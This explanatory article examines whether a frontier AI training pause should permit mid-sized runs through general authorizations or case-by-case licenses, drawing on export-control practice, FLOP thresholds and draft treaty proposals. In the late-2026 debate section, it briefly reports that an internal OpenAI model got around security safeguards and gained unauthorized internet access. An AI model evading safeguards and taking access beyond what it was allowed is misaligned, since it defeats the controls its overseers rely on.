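# General Authorizations and Case-by-Case Licensing of AI Training During a Frontier AI Pause

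## What a training pause would permit, and the kinds of permission

A pause on frontier AI training is a proposed binding halt, national or international, on training AI models above a set size. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones of the day.) As of December 2026, no government has imposed one. The published proposals would keep small models legal, and most of those that give numbers would also let developers carry out larger training runs, up to a higher limit, with official permission.

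Officials could give that permission through a general authorization, a published rule that lets anyone who meets its conditions go ahead. Or they could examine each proposed run and grant or refuse an individual license for it. Governments have used both for decades to control exports of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, so the record of export control can be used to test ideas about AI.

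### Training runs and FLOP

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the parameters. For a language model, a computer has the model predict each next word or word fragment (a "token") in a stretch of text, measures the error, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers call this first large-scale stage pre-training. In post-training, they then adjust the parameters further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) or by rewarding successful attempts at a task (reinforcement learning). Any computation that adjusts the parameters counts as a training run. Inference, the use of a finished model, does not change them.

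The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic steps in it. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For language models, engineers commonly estimate the total as

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six comes from two operations per parameter when the model processes a token, and about four more when the computer works out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

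FLOP measures the total computation in a training run, and FLOP per second measures how fast chips perform it. The Nvidia H100, the chip analysts use as a reference when comparing computing clusters, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and in practice might sustain 40% of that. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would need about a month for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, 16 would need about 18 days for 10²² FLOP, and a million would need about a month for 10²⁷ FLOP.

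### Why the proposals cap size

Training computation is a concern only because of what the resulting model might be able to do, such as help someone build a biological weapon or escape human control. But a regulator who gives permission before a run starts has no model to test yet. The developer can calculate the run's size from the plan, and inspectors can count the hardware it needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases its verification scheme on this. AI chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier development takes thousands of them.

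Training size is a flawed proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they set their limit low. Better algorithms and data also make models more capable at any given size, so a fixed limit allows stronger models every year. Scher and colleagues would address this by also restricting research into algorithms. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, conclude instead that the limit must come down over time. A lower limit covers more developers and costs more to enforce.

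It also makes violators harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size, a data center's cooling equipment starts to look like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents for a month, so inspectors could not rely on satellite images to enforce a ban at that level. Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, in one place outside a monitored facility. Inspectors cannot enforce the terms of a license or a general authorization against a developer whose chips they do not know about.

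### The debate in late 2026

Interest in limits extends to people at the companies that would be subject to them. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the signers included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. Within days, the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 names. The signers wanted the option to pause in case the technology advanced faster than they could manage, but they did not ask for a pause. They turned to government because, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained, no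 company can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage.

In September Amodei went further and called for a joint slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. The same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI intelligence should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

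Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states might develop the technology first, that the benefits are large, and that developers can build AI safely. He wants legislated speed limits instead. A binding speed limit would still raise much of the permission problem, since someone would have to decide which work may proceed under it.

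The US administration has resisted a slowdown. President Trump called the warnings a hoax and framed the matter as a race with China, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins." His former AI adviser David Sacks told companies that feared their own models to slow down on their own and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). The administration offered a one-page voluntary accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on September 29. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, leaves the companies to police themselves, and refers only vaguely to future laws. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model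 safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

An international pause looks even further off. The pause that Scher and colleagues propose relies on a coalition led by the United States and China, but *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) appeared in The Star on October 2, three days after the accord. Amodei does, however, credit the White House with steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

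Members of Congress have drafted bills, but none has become law. In September, lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three narrower bills that were under discussion in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, so it would license release after training rather than training itself. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closer to a training cap. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing center require companies to stay within limits on the growth of capabilities or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which presumably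 include computing power. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### Where the limits would fall

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found numerical limits in four. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The others, all from 2025, are *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

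| Proposal | Ban on training above | Permission or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |

The compute threshold for the strictest proposed ban is one-thousandth of the threshold for the loosest. Scher and colleagues estimate that two open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (from the Chinese company DeepSeek) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, respectively. The agreement they propose would ban a developer from repeating either run. Under the limits proposed by Miotti and colleagues or by Aguirre, either run would fall below the lower threshold for total training compute, so its size would not require the developer to get permission.

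Miotti and colleagues also cap the speed of a computing cluster at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and Aguirre caps it at 10²⁰. These are roughly the peak speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The lower cap would often matter more than the limit on total training compute, because a cluster running at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

The form of permission matters only in the middle band, because smaller runs need no permission and larger ones can't get it while the pause lasts. In the three proposals that define such a band, it covers a hundredfold range of sizes. Aguirre's band is the same as that of Miotti and colleagues, and it lies entirely above that of Scher and colleagues. The lower band starts at a run that 16 H100s could finish in under three weeks and ends at one that would take 1,000 of them a month. University groups and startups could plausibly work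 at that scale. The higher band starts at a run that would take 10,000 H100s a month and ends at one that would take a million of them a month, which only a small number of rich companies could afford. Reviewing every run looks far more manageable in the higher band. If the limits have to fall as algorithms improve, a regime that began with a few large applicants would gradually have to handle many small ones.

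The rules inside the band are less settled than its numerical limits. Koopmanschap and Barten describe Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre as proposing licensing, and Scher and colleagues as proposing monitoring. But the draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter, since it would require coalition authorities to approve such runs as well as monitor them. The approval procedure is part of the case for individual review. For post-training, Miotti and colleagues would require a license for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, regardless of how many FLOP it uses.

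Koopmanschap and Barten find that four of the eight proposals include approval by an authority before training, and two include licensing of developers or users. Their list of authorization methods omits published permissions that anyone who meets the conditions may use, although exporters rely on such permissions every day.

### From exemption to prohibition

The terms for these choices come from export control, which the US government has already applied to frontier AI. In June 2026 the White House blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks over fears that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it had to use export control law because the United States has no law specific to AI safety.

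Export rules range from exemption to prohibition. A printed novel is exempt because it falls outside the Export Administration Regulations, the US Commerce Department's rules for civilian goods and goods with both civilian and military uses. A bookseller can export it without filling in a form or meeting any conditions.

Under a general authorization, the controls apply, but the government has given permission in advance to everyone who meets its published conditions. In US export control, this is called a **license exception**. An engineer who flies abroad with controlled encryption software on her laptop can usually rely on the baggage exception without applying to anyone, if she owns the laptop, needs it for her own use and does not intend to sell it. Britain's equivalent is the **open general export licence**, or OGEL. A manufacturer that has repaired a foreign customer's controlled sensor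 under warranty can send it back under an OGEL for repaired goods. The manufacturer has to register first and keep records, which government inspectors may audit.

A **general license** works similarly. The US Treasury issues them under its sanctions programs, and one of them lets American companies sell most medicines to Iran. The Commerce Department also used the term for its export permissions until 1996, when it rewrote its rules and introduced license exceptions. Lawyers distinguish the two because an exception removes the need for a license, while a general license is itself a license. The exporter can ship without applying in either case, and "general authorization" covers both.

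Another kind of permission is the **individual license**, which covers only what the application describes. Suppose an American company wants to sell a factory in China a five-axis machine tool, which can cut precise parts for both cars and missiles. The company must apply to the Commerce Department and name the item, the buyer and the intended use. Commerce officials typically ask other departments for recommendations (interagency referral). They can then approve the sale, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. To sell to a different buyer, the company must apply again.

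Prohibition is at the far end, where an application would be pointless. A jeweler cannot ship gold watches to North Korea, for example, because of a ban on luxury goods that the UN Security Council first imposed in 2006.

The two middle forms, general authorizations and individual licenses, differ in who decides and when. The engineer with the laptop decides for herself whether she meets the conditions of a general authorization (self-classification), and an official may check later or never. The maker of the machine tool needs an individual license and waits while officials decide. How well a general authorization works therefore depends on its conditions and on the honesty and competence of the people who apply them to themselves. An individual license takes time even when approval is an easy decision, and it depends on officials who understand the application.

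Training runs could be placed on the same line. Under limits like those of Scher and colleagues, a run of 10²¹ FLOP would be exempt and one of 10²⁵ prohibited. For a weather model at 10²³, a regulator could publish one authorization covering every run of that type, or make each developer apply. Training differs from exporting a sensor because it takes weeks, so a regulator who learns of a misclassified run halfway through can still stop it, while a customs officer can't stop a sensor that has already reached the customer. That advantage ends with the run, because a finished model is a set of files that someone can copy.

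### Three positions

The first position is that officials should review every run in the band individually, because no list of conditions written in advance can reliably identify the dangerous ones. The second is that they should authorize whole classes of runs in advance, because most runs are routine and reviewing them would waste scarce expertise. The third is that they should vet developers and grant those that pass trusted-developer status, which would cover many runs without a separate decision on each.

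Much of the disagreement is about facts. The case for classes depends on whether anyone can tell a safe run from a dangerous one by features visible before it starts. This is hardest to settle for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside them), because a pause is meant to leave time for this work, but some of it requires training capable models. The case for individual review depends on how many applications would arrive and how many a regulator could read with care. The disagreement is also about how permit holders would behave. Some would misclassify their runs by mistake, and others might split a large run into pieces or trim it to fit just under a limit.

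Two design choices could narrow the gap between the positions. Officials might keep the power to require individual review of an authorized run by issuing a notice. The law might also set a default of approval or refusal for cases where the reviewer is in doubt.

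## The case for reviewing every run individually

Nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, which is why Scher and colleagues limit FLOP instead. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that people often learn of those abilities only after training, or even after release. An official who writes a general authorization still has to predict abilities for a whole class of runs, including runs that nobody has designed yet. Individual review at least lets the official look at the code and data of an actual run.

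Individual review would let officials reject a run whose methods they don't recognize, attach conditions to a borderline one, and arrange to test the model while it trains. Officials still couldn't tell from the code what a model will be able to do, so uncertainty would remain.

Advance permission also makes more sense when a mistake is permanent. For most activities, the law lets people act first and pay for any harm afterward. The legal scholar Jason Scott Johnston, a critic of environmental permits, notes that defenders of the permits usually justify them by pointing to harm that nobody can reverse or compensate. A dangerous AI model could do harm of that kind. Scher and colleagues warn that once such a model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which takes more invasive measures. They count between 50 and 100 models that had already been trained with more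 than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Because developers have released many of them openly, the draft agreement would not try to stop people from using them, only from training them much further.

A rough calculation shows how much the argument depends on the size of the possible harm. Let p be the chance that a run is dangerous, c the chance that a reviewer would catch it, L the loss if nobody does, and R the cost of a review, including the delay. Review is worth its cost when

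p × c × L > R

Suppose a review costs $200,000, a reviewer would catch one dangerous run in ten, and the loss from a dangerous run would be $1 trillion. Review is worth its cost if more than one run in 500,000 is dangerous. These figures are invented, but with a loss that large, even a poor reviewer is worth paying for. A reviewer who can't tell dangerous runs from safe ones (c = 0) adds cost and no protection, however large the loss.

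Applications also give officials facts they would otherwise lack. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issues export licenses, issued a rule on certain advanced chips. The rule requires applicants to list remote users of the chips who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are headquartered there (BIS 2026). Customs officers could not identify those users by inspecting the shipment. The law professors Biber and Ruhl (2016) point out in *The Permit Power Revisited* that an agency can also pool information from applicants to see how a whole field is developing.

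Scher and colleagues expect a similar benefit from reviewing mid-sized training runs. Officials would see some of the algorithmic progress that continues despite the ban, and could adjust the limits. They cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that trend continued, a run of 10²² FLOP three years from now would match a run of 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP today.

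Biber and Ruhl recommend general permits for activities that pose little risk and vary little from case to case, and individual permits for activities that are both risky and varied. For activities that are only risky or only varied, they recommend something in between. Training runs vary, since a weather model and a general-purpose chatbot can be the same size. Their risk is less clear, and Scher and colleagues themselves say that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far seemed innocuous. By this test, runs at the bottom of Scher and colleagues' band should get an intermediate form of permission, and the case for individual review gets stronger as runs get larger.

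Belfield argues for reviewing each of the largest runs individually, which a company can carry out only once or twice a year. He compares these runs to rocket launches and high-risk biology experiments, which already require regulators' approval in advance.

### How the United States reviews an export

President Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls* (1995) set out the procedure for individual export licenses, and the current regulation, BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, keeps nearly all of it. When an American company applies to sell a five-axis machine tool to a factory in China, BIS has nine days from registering the complete application to check that the company has classified the tool correctly and to ask for anything missing. In that time it can return the application because the sale needs no license, approve it, announce that it intends to refuse, or refer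 it to other departments. BIS itself considers the tool, its intended use, the reliability of everyone involved in the sale, and any intelligence about them.

The other departments bring different expertise. Defense looks mainly at national security and regional stability, and Energy at the spread of nuclear weapons. State has the widest range of concerns, including missiles, terrorism, crime control and sanctions. Justice is concerned with encryption and wiretapping equipment. For the machine tool, Energy might ask whether the factory could cut parts for uranium centrifuges, and State might ask whether it supplies a missile program. State also chairs standing groups on missiles, nuclear exports, and chemical and biological weapons, where specialists from several departments can discuss a case. A department can tell BIS not to send it certain types of application.

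The departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must give its reasons and cite the law and the regulation behind them. If it misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, on which they all sit. Its members advise, but the chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, decides. A department that objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries decide by majority vote, then to the Export Administration Review Board, where cabinet secretaries vote, and finally to the President. A Senate-confirmed official has to sign the first appeal, and the head of the department has to sign the later ones, which probably discourages appeals over small matters.

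An application must be settled or on the President's desk within 90 days. The time limits for the individual steps add up to exactly that:

| Step | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial processing | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Other departments | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair decides | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal | Dissenting department | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
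| Appeal | Dissenting department | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| Appeal to the President | Dissenting department | 5 | 90 |

The 90-day review can take much longer than 90 calendar days because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions or negotiates changes to the sale. It also stops while American officials check on the buyer, seek assurances from the buyer's government, or consult other countries. The 30 days' notice to Congress required for certain sales to Iran, North Korea and Syria doesn't count either. The President has no deadline. BIS had reportedly stopped issuing licenses on time by July 2026, according to a letter from the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

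Officials don't always work together as the rules intend. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that poor information-sharing and limited consultation compromise the integrity of the reviews. Decisions meant to be shared among several departments can also come to depend on one person. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, although the rules give him no defined role outside appeals.

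### A training run under the draft agreement

Article IV(2) of the draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed counterpart for AI. A staff of experts, the Coalition Technical Body, would run the agreement day to day. An Executive Council would sit above it, initially with only the United States and China as members.

Before a run in the middle band starts, the host country's government would report it to the Technical Body. The report would have to include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would then each have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse or demand changes. The inspectors would also check that the code uses only techniques on the Technical Body's whitelist.

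Suppose a Dutch hospital group wants to train a language model with 4 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens, some of them from its own patient records. By the 6 × N × D formula, training would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP, five times the threshold for requiring permission and one-twentieth of the threshold for the ban. On 64 H100s at 40% of peak speed, it would last a little over three weeks. A cluster of that size would already have to be in a monitored facility.

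The Dutch government files the report. Because the data includes medical records, the Technical Body's staff read them under supervision at the data center, and a log records what they open. The staff compare the FLOP estimate with the model's size and the number of tokens. If the hospital group held back some of the records, the Technical Body could refuse the run for that reason alone.

The Technical Body also approves a set of small modifications in advance. For example, if training becomes unstable, the engineers could reduce the size of each adjustment to the parameters without stopping to ask, as long as they reported the change.

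At the data center, the inspectors find that the code uses a new optimizer (the routine that calculates how to adjust each parameter) that isn't on the whitelist. The hospital group replaces it with an approved one, both sides sign, and training begins. A week later the Technical Body asks for a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and tests it. It can also ask for the finished model, and can order a halt if the results are worrying.

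Most of this work is checking that the run's size, data and methods match what the developer declared and what the rules allow. None of those checks would show what the finished model can do. The whitelist resembles the conditions of a general authorization, except that inspectors rather than the developer decide whether the run meets them. The checkpoints add more because they let officials test the model itself while they can still stop the run.

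Belfield would ask more of the developer. A company might have to submit a safety case, as the builders and operators of nuclear power plants do. This is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and it would include evidence about the model's expected abilities and risks, details of the company's security, and plans for testing. The run would go ahead only if the regulator were satisfied that the risks were low enough. Officials would have more to judge than a list of techniques, but the evidence about expected abilities would still rest on predictions that nobody can yet make with confidence.

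### Deadlock

American export officials can settle disputes because a department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection, a majority can overrule a dissenting department, and the President can make the final decision. The draft agreement has no equivalent rules. An inspector can block a run by doing nothing, since approval has to be in writing. The Executive Council acts only when all its members agree, so China and the United States could each prevent it from overruling their own inspectors. Article IV(2) also sets no deadlines. China could delay American runs to slow a competitor, and the United States could do the same in return.

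Scher and colleagues wrote the draft for governments that don't trust each other. They consider both countries essential to any agreement, and neither would be likely to join if the other could approve its own runs. If the main fear is a dangerous model, a deadlock is also the safer failure, because the run doesn't happen. Each government would have a reason not to refuse arbitrarily, since its own developers' runs would need the other's approval.

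Needing each other's signatures would not help the Dutch hospital group, because its government has no inspector at the site and therefore no signature to withhold. Negotiators could ease the problem without removing the veto by borrowing two of the American export rules. They could give inspectors 30 days to decide, and require any inspector who refuses to give written reasons that cite the relevant part of the agreement. A government could still block a run in bad faith, but it would have to put a reason on record.

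### Trade secrets

Under Article IV(2), American developers would have to open their code and data to Chinese inspectors, and vice versa. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leaks and include protections meant to cover trade secrets and personal, medical, banking and classified information. The Technical Body's staff would see data only under supervision, at the site or through a secure system, with safeguards against copying. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices.

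These safeguards still have gaps. An inspector can remember a clever method without copying anything. The Technical Body would share information about declared runs with both governments. A checkpoint of the finished model is the product itself, so a developer that hands one over has to trust the Technical Body to protect it from theft.

The whitelist would reduce the problem. Developers in the band could use only approved techniques, so their code should contain fewer secret methods worth stealing. But a developer that invented a better method would presumably have to disclose it to get it onto the list. A purely national regulator, like the one Belfield first describes, could review runs without foreign inspectors. Other countries would then have to trust that regulator's finding that the runs were within the limits, and it is hard to imagine the United States and China doing that for each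 other.

### Leverage over applicants

Richard Epstein, a law professor at New York University, has criticized what he calls the "permit power" since 1995. He means the arrangement in which a legislature forbids an activity, then lets an agency allow it on terms the agency chooses. Epstein called this a "complete inversion of the proper distribution of power" and a "racket".

Epstein (2011), in *Government by Waiver*, describes how officials use that power to get things the law doesn't entitle them to. A city excuses a builder from including cheap apartments if the builder pays for a school or a train station, and the builder agrees because a fight could end the project. A drug company accepts conditions that appear nowhere in the law because it has other applications before the same agency and fears retaliation. Delay gives the agency more leverage. Epstein observes, in a passage quoted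 by the blog Future of Capitalism (2013), that an official can take a few minutes to demand information that costs millions of dollars to collect, and that suing over a delay only makes it longer. AI developers under a pause would be in much the same position as the drug company, because they would have to bring one run after another to a single regulator.

In a later example from export licensing, Nvidia and AMD agreed in August 2025 to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licenses (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025). Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief said the government had published no regulation requiring the payment (Fortune, 2025). Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked what legal authority the administration had for it, and argued that if the sales endangered national security, the government should ban them instead of making money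 from them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The administration later attached a 25% fee to exports of the more powerful H200 chip, Tom's Hardware reported.

Krishnamoorthi's argument would also apply to a pause. Letting a regulator charge for permission threatens applicants, and it also threatens the public because it gives the regulator a reason to approve risky runs by companies that can pay.

In the original, longer version of their article, Biber and Ruhl (2014) agree with Epstein that the permit power is vast and easily abused, but they call most of the rest of his critique a caricature. Part of their answer is to use more general permits, which does little to support the case for reviewing every run. In the 2016 version, they also argue that individual permits tend to involve more public participation and closer judicial review. But training applications full of trade secrets would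 leave the public little to comment on, and Clinton's order on export licenses gives applicants no right to judicial review.

American exporters have some protection. When BIS intends to refuse a license, it must give its reasons, as far as national security allows, and say what changes, if any, might lead it to reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond and can appeal a final refusal. But these rules help companies whose applications fail, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay to get theirs approved.

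Epstein would ideally shrink the government until the problem mostly disappeared. Short of that, he wants judges to reject any condition unrelated to the application. An agency could require a factory to install a larger filter, for example, but not to donate to a wilderness fund. Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator could require an approved optimizer, better security or extra tests, but not a share of the revenue or a say in how a chatbot discusses politics. Lawmakers could write that rule into the licensing law and make the regulator publish its conditions, with trade secrets removed. Officials who write a general authorization also have power over developers, but they set the same published terms for everyone, which leaves them less room to bargain with any one company.

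## The case for authorizing classes of run in advance

Suppose a national weather service wants to train a forecasting model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, the size of the Dutch hospital group's run. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, it would hand over its code and data and wait for an American and a Chinese inspector to sign. If ten other weather services planned similar runs, officials would read ten more applications and presumably give the same answer each time. Supporters of class authorizations want officials to answer once, in a published rule, and spend the time saved on runs they don't understand.

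Biber and Ruhl distinguish the two kinds of permission by what happens when officials do nothing. A general permit, their term for a general authorization, lets people carry on an activity until the agency withdraws its approval, whereas a specific permit requires them to wait until the agency approves. An overworked or obstructive regulator therefore holds up every run that needs an individual license, while runs under a general authorization go ahead. In their account, the choice depends on the risk of harm and the burden each kind of permit places on the agency and the people who need it.

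### When a class rule is worth writing

The calculation that favored individual review can be extended to compare it with a class rule. As before, p is the chance of danger, L the loss and R the cost of a review. Let W be the cost of writing the rule, n the number of runs it covers, and A the average cost of checking a run that relies on it. Individual review might also catch dangerous runs that the rule's conditions and spot checks would miss. Let d be the extra chance of catching one. The rule is worth writing when

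n × (R − A − p × d × L) > W

This example keeps the invented figures of $200,000 for a review and $1 trillion for the loss, and adds $20,000 for a check and $5 million for writing the rule. If individual review catches nothing extra (d = 0), the rule pays for itself at the 28th run. If review catches one more of every 20 dangerous runs, the rule can pay for itself only if fewer than about one run in 280,000 is dangerous, however many runs it covers.

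Saving money on reviews is therefore a weak argument when the possible loss is so large. Supporters have to show that danger is extremely rare in some classes or that d is close to zero, and they have a decent argument for the second. A published rule can set the same limits on size, data and methods as the draft agreement, and inspectors at a monitored data center can check those limits without first approving the run. Reading the code in advance would add little, since it doesn't show what the finished model can do. Officials with fewer routine applications to read could also read the unusual ones more carefully, a benefit the formula leaves out.

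Small developers would gain the most. Biber and Ruhl point out that much of the cost of a permit is fixed, because every applicant has to work out which permits it needs and compile the required information. Established companies have done this before and can reuse their paperwork. The smallest runs that need approval under the draft agreement take 16 H100s about 18 days. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the computing costs about $20,000, and an application that cost $10,000 to prepare would raise the cost of the run by half.

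A class rule would also ease the deadlock between the United States and China. The draft gives each member of the Executive Council a veto over the Technical Body's decisions, so either government could still block a general authorization. But doing so would block every run in the class, including those of its own developers, whereas under case-by-case licensing it could stall a single rival's run by withholding approval.

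### Why a general permit is not an exemption

Officials could save even more work by exempting weather models altogether, but Biber and Ruhl explain that an agency can't single out one exempt project and bring it back under regulation. Under a general permit, the agency can demand information, set conditions, examine a particular project more closely and withdraw its approval.

Under the draft agreement's limits, for example, a training run of 10²¹ FLOP is exempt. If officials heard that a company was using a run of that size to train a model on virus genomes, they would have no right under those limits to see the data. If the company were relying on a general authorization, officials could ask for its records and suspend the permission while they read them.

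American environmental groups have fought for this distinction. In the 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to exempt some storm-water discharges from permits to avoid dealing with hundreds of thousands of sources. The groups that sued proposed general permits instead, and the courts endorsed the idea.

A general permit can become almost an exemption or almost an individual permit. Some general permits require no application or notice, and Biber and Ruhl concede that these are practically exemptions, since the agency doesn't know whom to inspect. If an agency instead adds too many demands specific to each case, it is in effect issuing individual permits, and American courts may require it to follow the procedures for individual decisions. Under a notice of intent, which falls between these extremes, the permit holder tells the agency what it plans to do and may proceed unless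 the agency moves to stop it. That arrangement suits training, since officials can still stop a run that has begun.

### Moving the work from applications to the rule

General permits mostly shift the regulator's work to an earlier stage. An agency that issues individual permits needs staff and procedures, but it can wait to judge an activity until someone applies. Before issuing a general permit, an agency usually has to establish that the whole class of activities is unlikely to do significant harm. In the United States, it may also have to assess environmental effects, take public comments and defend the permit in court.

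For weather models, officials would probably test existing models, ask specialists what else a model could learn from the same data, and publish a draft authorization. Outsiders could comment more usefully on the draft than on an application, because the draft would contain no developer's trade secrets.

Britain based its newest general authorization on past decisions about individual applications. The Export Control Joint Unit, the government office that licenses exports, reviewed its decisions on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It found that it had consistently approved exports to certain destinations and that these posed little risk, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *The UK’s new consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence*. In June 2026 it added South Korea, Singapore, Chile, Uruguay and the British Overseas Territories to the destinations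 that exporters can supply under an open general export licence (OGEL), and it expects to receive over 500 fewer applications a year as a result. Thomson Reuters' *UK introduces new consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence (OGEL)* (2026) reports that more destinations may follow as the review continues.

A regulator at the start of a pause would have no past decisions to review. It could license the first runs individually and write a class rule once it had approved enough similar ones. It could also test existing models, such as a weather model, before deciding whether to let others train similar ones. These tests would provide better evidence about narrow models than about general ones, whose abilities people often discover only after release.

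The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, has advised agencies on how to choose between general and individual permits. Its recommendation, *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015), is based on research by its consultants Biber and Ruhl. The recommendation encourages agencies to keep the burden of permits low for themselves and permit holders while maintaining the protection the law requires. When ACUS announced the project, it suggested that a modest system of general permits might be politically viable where individual permits would provoke a backlash.

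Biber and Ruhl recommend starting with how risky and how varied an activity is, then list seven considerations that might justify moving toward general permits. They warn against relying on only one, especially political resistance. Two of the seven, the burden on small applicants and the burden on the agency, fit mid-sized training runs well. Two others count against a class rule. An agency can rely more on general permits if it has no substantial need for new information, or if it doesn't need the help that individual permits give to enforcement, but a pause regulator would want both. By this test, permission with no reporting would be a mistake, and a general authorization would need to supply much of the information that applications otherwise provide.

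### How the British license works

The Export Control Joint Unit's *Open General Export Licence (Export of Dual-Use items)* (2026) shows how a general authorization can supply that information. The license, which took effect on June 25, 2026, covers the export of most goods, software and technology on the dual-use control list to the European Union, the United States and a few dozen other places. Some items are excluded for every destination. For newly added destinations, the exclusions also include body armor, protective suits against chemical weapons, and software for breaking into computers. Officials could therefore add Singapore without deciding that every item was safe to send there.

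An exporter also can't use the license if the government has told it that the items may be for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for certain military purposes. The same applies if the exporter knows this itself, or has grounds to suspect it and hasn't made all reasonable inquiries.

Before first using the license, an exporter registers online and states where it will keep its records and where officials can inspect them, as Baker McKenzie's *UK introduces new open general export licence for dual use items* explains. It can generally start using the license as soon as it has registered. One registration can cover a large institution. The University of Manchester's *New export licence reference for controlled exports* (2026) told staff that the university had registered and that they should stop using two older reference numbers.

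Exporters must keep records of each export for at least four years after the end of the year in which it took place. For physical goods, they put their license reference on the customs declaration, so customs officers can match the shipment to a registered user. Only a few OGELs had the customs condition when the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2026/13* (2026) announced in May that all relevant ones would get it.

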